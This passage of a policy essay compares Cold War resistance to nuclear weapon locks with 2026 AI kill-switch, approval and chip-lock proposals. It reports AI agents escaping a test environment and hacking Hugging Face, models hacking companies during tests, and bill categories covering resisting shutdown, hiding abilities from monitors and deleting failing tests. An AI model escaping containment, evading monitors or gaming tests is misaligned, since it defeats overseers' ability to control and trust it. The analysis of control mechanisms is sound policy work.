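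Blair's account and the Air Force's both have gaps. Blair's experience covers about two years, and his claim about the 1960s rests on his reading of two manuals for different models, Minuteman II and Minuteman III. None of the passages he quotes gives a reason for the zeros, so the motive he attributes to Strategic Air Command is his interpretation. According to Blair, the Air Force's reply to Congress illustrated the panel installed in 1977 and described its procedure as that of the 1970s, without mentioning the change.

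An engineer with the original drawings or a surviving panel could find out whether any setting other than zero would have blocked the enabling command. To establish the motive, historians would need the instruction that fixed the switches at zero and a record of the reasons for it. Kennedy's 1962 order did not apply to Minuteman, so they would also need McNamara's order to lock the missiles to see what Strategic Air Command had to do.

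The episode counts as nominal compliance only if Blair is right that Strategic Air Command was required to restrain its crews and chose a code they knew to avoid doing so. If nobody had yet required a code from outside the crew, the crews' ability to launch without one shows only that the government was slow to decide.

A better-documented case of a service bypassing a control involves the B61-5, a bomb for F-4 fighters on alert in Europe. Besides its PAL, the bomb had a safety switch that stayed open until it received a distinctive electrical signal, to keep an accident from arming the weapon. The ageing F-4 could not send this signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practicable time. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when crews loaded the bomb, so its aircraft stood on peacetime alert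 without one of the bomb's two safety features against an accidental nuclear explosion. Stevens was a party to the argument, but he describes a choice of procedure and doesn't have to guess at a secret motive.

### Submarines, and a comparison with Britain

The Navy had a good case for exempting its submarines. The Columbia University survey gives three grounds: an enemy was unlikely to capture a weapon at sea, no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and communication with submarines was difficult. The first two remove most of Congress's reasons for wanting locks. The third is the most severe form of Lemnitzer's objection about lost communications.

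Extremely low frequency radio, one of the systems for reaching submarines, carries only about one bit a minute after error correction. A decimal digit contains about 3.3 bits, so a six-digit unlock code would take about 20 minutes to send and a twelve-digit code about 40. Very low frequency radio is faster, at roughly the speed of a slow teleprinter, but requiring the crew to wait for a code would still give the enemy another message to jam.

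Instead of a lock, the Navy used a launch procedure that involved announcements over the public-address system, several different keys and most of the crew. This made it very hard for one officer to fire a missile secretly, but it could not stop a crew that agreed to fire one, perhaps because they had lost contact and believed their country was under attack.

Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* says that submarine crews could technically launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Defense Department finished installing the Trident Coded Control Device on all submarine-launched missiles. Its source for that date is the Secretary of Defense's annual report of February 1995, which could only have given 1997 as a target. The Columbia University survey lists a submarine force newsletter, numbered 2-97, on the Navy's plans to add such controls, which suggests that some of the work was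 still to come in 1997. Blair and colleagues write that the unlock code now arrives with the launch order and that two senior officers must also take the firing key from a safe.

The British services faced no order like Kennedy's, and neither the Royal Navy nor the Royal Air Force adopted PALs. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in November 2007 that Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended them to the defence secretary, Denis Healey, in 1966. The Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. According to the programme, the air force armed its bombs by turning a key like that of a bicycle lock, and it kept these bombs until 1998. Britain's Trident submarines could also fire without a code from shore.

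The Royal Navy's argument was about honour, and some American officers felt the same way about much less intrusive equipment. Between 1959 and 1961, before any PAL was in service, Sandia added sensors, nicknamed "goofproofers", to warheads to prevent accidents during handling. Stevens heard that a Sandia manager was bluntly told that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

### What lowered the resistance

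Kennedy's order is the best-documented reason the services adopted the locks. Within months, some weapons in Europe had them, while the decision on Minuteman, which the order left out, waited for a study. But a presidential order did not ensure that anyone checked the results. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether crews had installed safety modifications on time. The next routine review would reveal any gap, usually years later. He was writing about safety equipment, but the same weakness would help explain why Schlesinger learned only during a crisis that so many weapons still had no PAL.

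The Atomic Energy Commission also received an extra $23 million for the work from outside the services' budgets, so the services did not have to give up aircraft or missiles to pay for those locks. It is reasonable to infer that this softened their opposition. The B-1 and F-4 cases support this inference, since in both a control feature lost out where it would have needed equipment on the Air Force's own aircraft.

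The change of name from "prescribed" to "permissive" is well documented, but its effect is doubtful. Stevens writes that the services insisted on it during the studies of 1961, some of which recommended no locks. Other accounts say civilians chose the friendlier name to win the services over, and Garwin thought it had largely worked. A large effect seems unlikely, because officials were already writing "permissive link" in the autumn of 1961, and a year later Lemnitzer still objected to locks on weapons held only by American forces. The services probably won a concession on the wording while losing the argument over the locks themselves.

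General Stevenson recognized at the time that locks would make dispersal easier. Historians often give this as the main reason the military accepted them, but there is less evidence that it persuaded the services as a whole. Kennedy's halt on weapons shipments to Europe briefly made dispersal depend on progress with the locks. But shipments resumed in 1962 without waiting for the locks to be installed, so commanders no longer needed to accept a lock to get a weapon.

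The batteries and chargers for the early PALs were unreliable, which gave officers a real grievance. Two Sandia engineers, Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, went to Europe to work through the faults with the troops and send design changes home. According to Stevens, this eased some of the "extreme resentment" among officers who believed that civilians had forced equipment on them that endangered their missions. Even so, officers, some of them retired, still confronted him about PALs years later.

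The locks themselves also improved. The table, based on the Columbia University survey, shows what the main designs offered.

| Design | Length of code | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | With the four-digit version, two people could each hold half the combination |
| Category A, for missiles | 4 digits | Crews opened it with a portable electronic device |
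| Category B, for bombs | 4 digits | Crews could open it from some cockpits, check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
| Category D | 6 digits | One transmission could open a group of weapons; other codes served for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar functions with a longer code |

Category D dealt with part of the communications problem. A headquarters would have to send 6,000 digits to open 1,000 weapons with separate six-digit codes, but only six digits if the weapons shared a group code. The code system also favoured readiness. Cotter wrote that holding the codes in too few places could leave the force unable to survive an attack, and that planners gave survival high priority. They distributed the codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons. Later equipment made the codes easier to manage. Sandia Lab News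 (2002) reported that a system for recoding weapons under full encryption had entered service in Europe on 30 November 2001.

The services were slow to adopt stronger locks after engineers had developed them, which suggests that they didn't want better protection for its own sake. The first electromechanical switch made a noise as it worked, and a Sandia engineer, John Kane, found a way to pick it after a two-week attempt at a National Security Agency facility had failed. By 1964 engineers had shown that they could build a weapon that disabled itself if someone tried to bypass its lock. Stevens recalls that the advanced projects were complete by about 1965, but Sandia then disbanded the design team and shelved the technology until a customer appeared. The services later adopted this protection in weapons with Category D and F locks.

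Improvements in communications and warning weakened the case for leaving crews able to act alone. Knight-Boyle cites these improvements as part of the reason presidents could withdraw pre-delegated authority during the Cold War. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, attributed the withdrawal to a growing recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications probably also helped bring coded controls to the submarines, since a crew that can expect to receive an order can also expect to receive a code.

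The Minuteman change of 1977 is the clearest example of a service coming to want a lock. Blair described it in 2004, after recounting his own campaign, in which he wrote to the Air Force, went through Congress and published an article on terrorism. A document from the time of the change supports his explanation. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer missile crews, under a programme called Rivet Save. Nuclear Companion, a reference website, puts the reduction at a third of the crew members. The remaining crews would spend more time on alert, so the Air Force proposed letting one of the two people in a launch centre sleep.

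That plan conflicted with the rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. A code held outside the crew solved the problem, because the officer who stayed awake could not enable the missiles without it. According to the command's official history for 1977, quoted by Blair, the new panels were meant to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". Fifteen years after Kennedy's order, Strategic Air Command accepted an outside key-holder because the lock let it run the same missiles with fewer people. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

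## Was the resistance about reliability or about independence?

Officers who opposed the locks talked mostly about readiness, discipline and communications. They may have meant what they said, but they may also have found these arguments more persuasive in Washington than an open demand for control over their weapons. Three explanations fit at least part of the record. They lead to different predictions about which weapons the officers would have objected to locking and what would have changed their minds.

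| Explanation | What worried the commanders | Weapons they should have objected to locking | What should have ended the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The lock adds a way for the weapon to fail in war | Any weapon, whoever holds it | Tests and better hardware |
| Independence | Outsiders gain a say over the service's own weapons | The service's own, but not an ally's | Keeping the code inside the service, or getting something valuable in return |
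| Absent key-holder | Whoever has the code will be dead, out of reach or mistaken when the weapon is needed | Those that headquarters finds hardest to reach | Backup headquarters, better communications or early release of the code |

If the services were worried about reliability, Sandia could have ended the dispute by building a better lock, but if they were defending their independence, even a perfect lock would have met nearly the same resistance.

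The engineering case against locks also involves deterrence. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) warned against design features that make the system "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". An enemy who believes a first strike could leave American weapons unusable has a strong reason to strike early. A commander could therefore oppose a lock for the country's sake and not just his own.

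### Why armed services resist outside control

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019; NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), calls Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* the most systematic study of how civilian control of nuclear weapons developed. Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, from delegative control, in which they pass it to commanders. A PAL whose code stays at a distant headquarters is an assertive control, while a bomber commander with a working weapon and standing permission to use it is under delegative control.

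Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that this two-way division has held back thinking about smaller nuclear powers. Every state gives its units the ability to use its weapons at some point, but some do so in peacetime and others early, midway or late in a conflict. On this view, the argument over PALs was partly about timing. An officer who feared only the loss of his headquarters could have accepted a lock that headquarters opened at the start of a crisis, but one who wanted independence would have wanted the weapon unlocked in peacetime too. These motives are harder to tell apart because American planners also feared what Wellerstein calls a "bolt out of the blue" attack, which would leave no early stage in which to release the codes.

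Feaver's wider theory treats civilians as employers and the armed services as employees. The services "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences instead, which need not involve laziness. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes it, the two sides wanted very different things during the Cold War, but the services worked because civilians could monitor them fairly easily and officers expected to be punished for shirking. Officers had seen an unpopular president, Harry Truman, dismiss a hero, General Douglas MacArthur.

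A simple version of this reasoning applies to the locks. Suppose a service gains G by evading a control, civilians have a probability d of finding out, and the penalty if they do is P. The service should comply when d × P is greater than G. Truman raised every officer's estimate of P. But d varies from one control to another, and it was probably low for the locks, since Stevens knew of no routine check on whether crews had fitted safety modifications on time. We would then expect the services to accept the order openly but quietly fall behind in carrying it out. There is no sign that any service openly refused Kennedy's order, but many tactical weapons still had no lock in 1974.

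The political scientist Scott Sagan puts more weight on organisational self-interest. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he writes that a service may act quite rationally to protect its "power, size, autonomy or organizational essence" without serving the military as a whole, let alone the country. Interests also differ within a service, between crews and their commanders and between field units and headquarters. Sagan considers the United States a tough test of this theory because its civilian control of the military is unusually strong.

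Sagan also describes "goal displacement", in which an organisation becomes fixed on a narrow measure of success and loses sight of its overall purpose. Officers in a command that judges itself by how many missiles it can launch on order will sincerely call a lock a defect, so the independence explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. In a policy brief, Sagan suggests that the armed forces might hold on to much of the power over nuclear policy, partly to guard their freedom to run their own operations and partly because a belief that they must be able to respond quickly makes close civilian supervision harder. He offers this as one possibility and says the answer is unclear.

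An analyst can trace almost any objection to some interest of the organisation, so this kind of theory needs evidence that would have looked different if the officers had simply been right about the locks.

### Why lock an ally's bomb and not an American one?

Lemnitzer accepted locks on weapons that allies might seize but doubted their value on weapons that only Americans handled. This is weaker evidence against the reliability explanation than it first appears. A lock that might fail under an American aircraft might also fail under a German one, but a commander who cared nothing for independence could still have made the same distinction.

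Let r be the amount by which a lock reduces the chance of misuse, and f the amount by which it raises the chance that the weapon fails when ordered. If M is the harm from misuse and F the harm from failure, the lock is worth having when

r × M > f × F.

Suppose misuse would be 100 times as harmful as failure, and the lock adds a 10% chance of failure because headquarters may be lost. The lock is worth having if it removes a risk of misuse greater than 10% ÷ 100, or 0.1%. A commander who puts that risk at 1% for the allied aircraft and 0.01% for the American one should lock only the bomb on the allied aircraft.

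The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. If the same headquarters holds both codes, f is the same for both bombs, so the only difference is how far the commander trusts each crew. Nobody had measured that risk for American crews, and the services were in effect vouching for their own people. Stern had already described how an obedient American officer might fire by mistake. The transcript of Lemnitzer's session with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that the committee had criticised how the military chose its American custodians. By September 1962 an inspection had found improvements, including more attention to the custodians' emotional stability and checks on their backgrounds. Officials would hardly have bothered with such screening if they had thought the American risk was negligible.

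The independence explanation therefore predicts the line Lemnitzer drew, but an honest officer who trusted his own side too much would have drawn the same one. In either case, better hardware would not have changed where he drew it.

### The legislators who agreed

Holifield and his colleagues shared Lemnitzer's doubts about locking American weapons, even though they had no missiles or bombers of their own to protect. This suggests that the objections were not only about military independence.

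Deference to General Lemnitzer is a poor explanation for this committee's behaviour. *Principals with Agency* (2022) reports that scholars generally agree that civilians tend to defer to the military, though not on how much deference is too much. But in 1960 this committee had sharply criticised the Defense Department for making arrangements with a foreign country over nuclear weapons without first telling the committee. It had also written to the president about the locks before Lemnitzer appeared, and at the hearing Holifield raised the subject of American ships before the general did.

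A better explanation is that the committee was concerned about foreign access, so a lock on a ship with an all-American crew seemed to have drawbacks and no benefit. The legislators' agreement shows that a person could reach Lemnitzer's position without loyalty to a military service, but it doesn't show that the position was correct.

### What "reliability" meant

Wiesner told Kennedy in May 1962 that the locks would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability, but the objections continued. If officers had worried only about the device itself, his assurance should have eased their concern, although he gave no test results.

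But "inherent" reliability left out the delivery of the code from headquarters to the weapon, which was Lemnitzer's main concern in September. Officers had good reason to count that delivery as part of the weapon's reliability, and the US military still measures it. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a June 2020 US Strategic Command instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. One quantity in the instruction includes "the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message", which is the order to use the weapons, and then do everything needed to carry it out. By that standard, a working bomb is unreliable if its crew doesn't have the code, so the engineering explanation overlaps with the fear that whoever holds the code will be absent.

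Wiesner had also answered that fear by offering to let the custodian beside the weapon hold the number if necessary. An officer worried only about losing headquarters should have welcomed this offer, but Lemnitzer did not mention it in September.

It would be unfair to read much into his silence, because the offer was only a possibility. In his memorandum on the permissive link, Taylor listed what the locks' developers still needed to know, including where in the chain of command the code would be kept. Until somebody settled that, a commander could not tell whether the lock would move authority to his own headquarters or to Washington, and he might reasonably have assumed it would be Washington.

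### How real was the absent key-holder?

Presidents took the danger seriously enough to give some commanders launch authority in advance. According to Feaver and Geers, as many as seven senior commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The argument for this dates to at least 1950, when General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, said that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. His successor, Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority". Norstad received advance authority during the Cuban missile crisis, to use if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Power and Norstad both opposed the locks. A lock whose code was in Washington would have made their authority useless if Washington were destroyed.

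Later analysis suggests that Lemnitzer's fear was sound. *Images and Risks of Nuclear War*, written before the Soviet Union collapsed, estimates that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1% to 5% of its weapons. Many weapons would probably survive such an attack, but the organisations needed to direct them would not. The estimate is for later and larger arsenals than those of 1962, so it supports his reasoning more than any particular figure for his time.

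LeMay also shows how easily this fear can turn into a desire for independence. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. His argument in 1950 had been about what to do without a president, but by 1957 he was prepared to act on his own reading of the enemy's intentions, even though the president might be alive and reachable.

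### Did the locks follow the communications?

If poor communications were the reason some forces went without outside codes, the forces that were easiest to reach should have received the codes first. Submarines fit this pattern, since they had the worst communications and were the last to get a coded control.

The reliability explanation fits the other forces less well. The alert aircraft in Europe, some of which depended on local telephone lines, were among the first to get locks. Minuteman crews sat in fixed launch centres in the United States, which headquarters could reach far more easily than a submarine, at least until an attack began, yet they could enable their missiles without an outside code until 1977. The government was partly responsible for that, because the Department of Defense had put off the decision on Minuteman locks in 1963. Still, the order in which the forces got locks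 followed Congress's worry about allied custody much more closely than the quality of the telephone lines.

Aircraft carriers can receive ordinary radio, so the Navy had a weaker communications argument for them than for submarines, yet their weapons seem to have gone without locks too. The Navy's other two arguments, about capture and foreign custody, did apply to carriers, and both were essentially about trust in American crews.

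Tradition may also have played a part. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's theory, and the Navy's was distinctive. Feaver and Geers point out that for centuries naval commanders sailed with orders for what to do when nobody could reach them. To officers raised in that tradition, being out of contact was a normal part of command. Waiting for a code may therefore have seemed stranger to them than to army officers, though this is an inference from naval history and the Navy is not on record as arguing it.

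### What the evidence supports

The worry that the lock itself might fail explains the complaints about early batteries and rushed hardware, but not much else. The fear that whoever held the key might be absent better explains what the officers said, and it was a reasonable fear in 1962. But it doesn't explain which weapons they wanted to exempt. A desire for independence explains the exemptions, and so does excessive trust in their own people, which has the same practical effect.

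The mix of motives probably varied between forces. Communications was the main concern for submarines, while both communications and trust were important for American weapons in Europe. For Minuteman, there is little basis for judging Strategic Air Command's motives before 1977 without knowing what McNamara had ordered it to do.

We don't know how much a conscious desire for independence motivated the resistance. The closest evidence is Pender's account of the Chiefs' 1961 paper, in which they distrusted anything that bypassed the chain of command and claimed that weighing law and politics was primarily a military task. Lemnitzer was more tactful. He told the committee that agencies like his never lacked suggestions from outsiders who would not have to answer for the results, then assured the members that he welcomed theirs. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*,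 written after he had served as a senior Pentagon official, says that professionals have an impulse to reject outside interference in matters where they feel uniquely competent, and that outsiders have a matching impulse to interfere. To find out how far the professionals' impulse drove the resistance to PALs, a historian would need what officers wrote to each other as well as what they told civilians.

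### Six predictions for other operators

The record suggests six predictions about any operator facing an outside control. They rest on one case in one country. They were also written after many of the AI disputes of 2024 to 2026, so matching those disputes is weaker evidence than forecasting them would have been. Each prediction therefore comes with a result that would count against it.

**P1. Operators frame their objections as concerns about reliability, even where independence is at stake.** The record moderately supports this. Officers talked mainly about readiness, an argument that is effective because outsiders find it hard to answer. *Principals with Agency* notes that the American public hesitates to question the military's expert judgement and that politicians expect to gain approval by siding with the military. In principle this advantage should have been smaller for nuclear weapons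 because, as Slocombe observes, nobody has operational experience with them beyond the two bombs dropped on Japan. The Royal Navy is a partial counterexample, since it openly appealed to its officers' honour. The prediction fails if operators argue mainly from ownership or rights, or if they drop their objections once independent tests show that a control works.

**P2. Resistance is strongest over the operator's own assets.** The evidence for this is strong, because Lemnitzer explicitly made this distinction and the carriers and submarines ended up exempt. The reason for the pattern is less certain, since operators would show the same pattern if they simply thought their own people posed little risk. The prediction would be refuted if an operator fought just as hard against controls on other people's systems, or welcomed a lock on its own systems while opposing one on a rival's.

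**P3. The central fear is that the key-holder will be absent or mistaken in a crisis.** The evidence strongly supports the fear of an absent key-holder, which was Lemnitzer's main example and the reason for pre-delegation. Support for the fear of a mistaken one is weak, because the officers said little about a president who could be reached but made the wrong decision. The prediction would be wrong if operators complained mostly about everyday burdens, or if a credible backup key-holder did not change their objections.

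**P4. Operators ask for trials, delay and exemptions.** Support is strong for delay and exemptions, which appear throughout the record, but weaker for trials. Lemnitzer asked for a careful look before the government went further, but it was the congressional committee that wanted operating experience first, and the Defense Department that waited for a study of Minuteman. Such requests can also be sensible when a device is new. It would count against the prediction if operators accepted a control on the government's schedule and scope, or refused it outright without proposing an alternative.

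**P5. Untested controls drift into nominal compliance.** Support is only moderate, because the most famous example, the Minuteman zeros, is disputed. The bypassed safety switch on the F-4's bomb is firmer evidence, though it was a safety device, not a lock. Feaver's "paradox of control" offers a plausible mechanism. The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to create workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand. Feaver also separates the hardware from the "software", the rules on who holds the codes, and the "wetware", the people who apply them. A well-built lock gives no protection if everyone in the unit knows the code, and an inspector who examines only the lock will miss this. The prediction would be refuted if controls left untested for years usually worked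 when somebody tried them, or if regular testing made no difference.

**P6. Resistance falls when deployment requires the lock.** The record is mixed. Strategic Air Command embraced an outside code when it allowed the command to run its missiles with fewer people, and General Stevenson saw early on that locks would let commanders spread their weapons out. But Washington never made locks a firm condition for receiving weapons in Europe. Officials announced the resumption of shipments at the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, five weeks before Kennedy ordered the locks, so we don't know whether commanders would have dropped their objections to get the weapons. An operator that gave up a valuable deployment to avoid a lock would count against the prediction, as would one that took the deployment and kept fighting the lock just as hard.

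## What outside controls on AI have been proposed, and who would hold the key?

Most of the AI controls that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 are kill switches, which would let the government order the company serving a model to stop it. A few are usage locks on a model or a chip, like a PAL. The two kinds should provoke different objections, because Lemnitzer's fear of a destroyed headquarters applies only to a usage lock. An operator facing a kill switch has more reason to fear the key-holder's mistakes than the key-holder's absence.

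### The AI Kill Switch Act

The clearest example of a kill switch is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would give the key to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company would come under the bill if it met all of these conditions:

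- It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Few companies would qualify, according to TechTarget. The conditions measure size rather than danger, so a start-up that had used $200 million of computing power would not be covered until its sales reached the threshold. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

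A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rule, CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would have to consider gentler measures too, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The backup is the part of the bill that comes closest to protecting the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. But CISA would only have to consider it, so the final rule could require an off switch without requiring any backup for a hospital or power company that relied on the model.

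The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

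Of the incidents the bill defines, only the one based on deaths or damage requires any harm to have occurred. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Read literally, the lost-control category might also cover an everyday failure, such as a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The main protection against overuse is a requirement that the government's action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

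The power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes authority over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". It presents the bill as a response to two recent cases, including one in June 2026 in which the Department of Commerce used an export law to cut off two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. But under the bill's text, the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", and the bill's list of incidents does not include having a dangerous ability.

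The other case was a breach of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. It is uncertain whether the bill would have covered this, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during "other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense, because companies would have a reason to test less if finding bad behaviour in a test could bring a federal order. But the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the breach was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The question matters for other developers too, since Anthropic and Meta models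 had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC interview republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### After the government gives an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users and operators as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, operating data or an inspection. The nuclear programme seems to have had no comparable check.

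The check comes late, though, because the bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown before an emergency. A switch could go untested for years, and P5 predicts that compliance becomes nominal over time when controls aren't tested. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed on the day of the order might therefore avoid a fine by repairing it a few weeks later.

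The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who had issued the order, to reconsider it, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore be offline for seven days before it had an answer. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not provide for suspending the order during that review.

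These rules favour stopping an AI quickly over protecting against a mistaken stop. That may be right when an agent is attacking other computers, because suspending the order would let the attack continue. But a wrong order would do most of its damage before anybody outside the department reviewed it.

Most violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, more than the smallest covered company's daily revenue of roughly $1.4 million. Disobeying an emergency order carries a fine of up to $20 million a day. Before imposing either fine, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and must consider its good faith and any earlier violations.

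The company's own staff would still carry out the shutdown. As DW points out, the Kill Switch Act would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, much as the US relied on field commanders in Europe to follow standing orders before PALs were installed. The Act would add inspections and fines, but no physical barrier like a PAL.

Mark Beall, a supporter of the bill and president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that the control would make wider deployment possible, much as General Stevenson argued about the locks. Beall said in the press release that developers who can shut down their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". He does not speak for the companies, which may not agree.

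The bill has made little progress. Peter Hall reported in "What even is an AI kill switch?" (*Scientific American*, 15 September 2026) that it was still in committee, and researchers were still describing it as a proposal in mid-November. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Shutdown orders in Britain and California

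British legislators considered an amendment on shutting down data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI models run, but the government rejected it in September 2026. Closing a data centre can be easier than ordering a developer to stop a model, because officials need to know only where the harmful system is running, not which company made it. However, other customers may also lose the use of their computers in the building.

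California's proposal began with an executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026), but it did not require a shutoff. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers. One of them, former White House official Jason Goldman, said the order raised the question of "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

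The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the shutdown power as a system of several layers rather than a single on-off switch.

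California's plan differs from the federal bill in two ways that matter for the nuclear comparison. The state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), so the operator would get the first chance to act. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down, which would address the problem of an untested switch if the person judging the demonstration were independent. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The report therefore suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose and hire their own.

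Companies would also have to report most serious safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. The deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk would remain 24 hours. Faster reporting matters for a kill switch because officials cannot order a company to stop something they have not heard about. The federal bill allows 15 days.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

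### Approval before release

The closest AI counterpart to a PAL is a rule that keeps a new model off the market until the government approves it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, included such a rule in the MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December 2026. The news release carried by Targeted News Service presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce. It would leave stronger state laws in force. Congress has not passed it.

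The existing federal arrangement has no such lock. In June 2026 President Donald Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release, for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials can look at the model during that time, but the company decides when to release it.

A power to block models falls between voluntary tests and required approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give Washington this power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. If the regulator fails to act because it is overworked, short of experts or closed by a budget dispute, a developer can still release its model under a blocking power, but not under an approval rule. A developer facing an approval rule would therefore have some reason to make Lemnitzer's argument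 about an absent key-holder, although the likely cause would be a backlog rather than an attack on the regulator's headquarters.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Had Congress passed it, California might have been blocked from holding a key of its own. The nuclear services argued with Washington over whether to have any outside key-holder, while AI companies may face several with different rules.

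An approval rule, like a PAL, forbids use by default. But a PAL physically stops a crew from using a weapon without the code, and no proposed approval rule would make it impossible for a company to publish a model without permission. The code for a nuclear weapon also arrives when somebody wants to fire it, possibly in the middle of an attack, whereas a regulator could study a model for weeks in ordinary conditions. But the regulator must judge in advance how the model will behave in uses that nobody has yet tried.

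The control no longer restricts a model once the regulator approves its release, just as a PAL no longer restricts a weapon once headquarters sends the code. To stop an approved model, a government also needs a kill switch. A rule that covers only release would miss models that developers are still testing, and it was during testing that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How a lock in a chip would work

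Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, and a lock in the chip could stop an operator who ignored the law. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall. Each chip in a data centre would need to receive a message every minute: "If it doesn't come in from the authorities, then the system does not operate". Engineers call this a keep-alive signal. To be secure, the message would need a digital signature that the chip could check, and a date or serial number so that nobody could record a message and replay it later.

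A keep-alive signal is stricter than a PAL because the chip locks itself again unless it keeps receiving permission. The key-holder can stop the chip by withholding that permission, without sending a stop order that an operator could ignore or jam. But the military's complaint about communications applies even more strongly here, because the operator needs constant contact with the key-holder rather than a single contact in a war.

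The designer can reduce this by making each permission last longer. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute failure in the system that sends the messages, if permissions expire at evenly spaced times and each chip requests a new one only when the old one expires.

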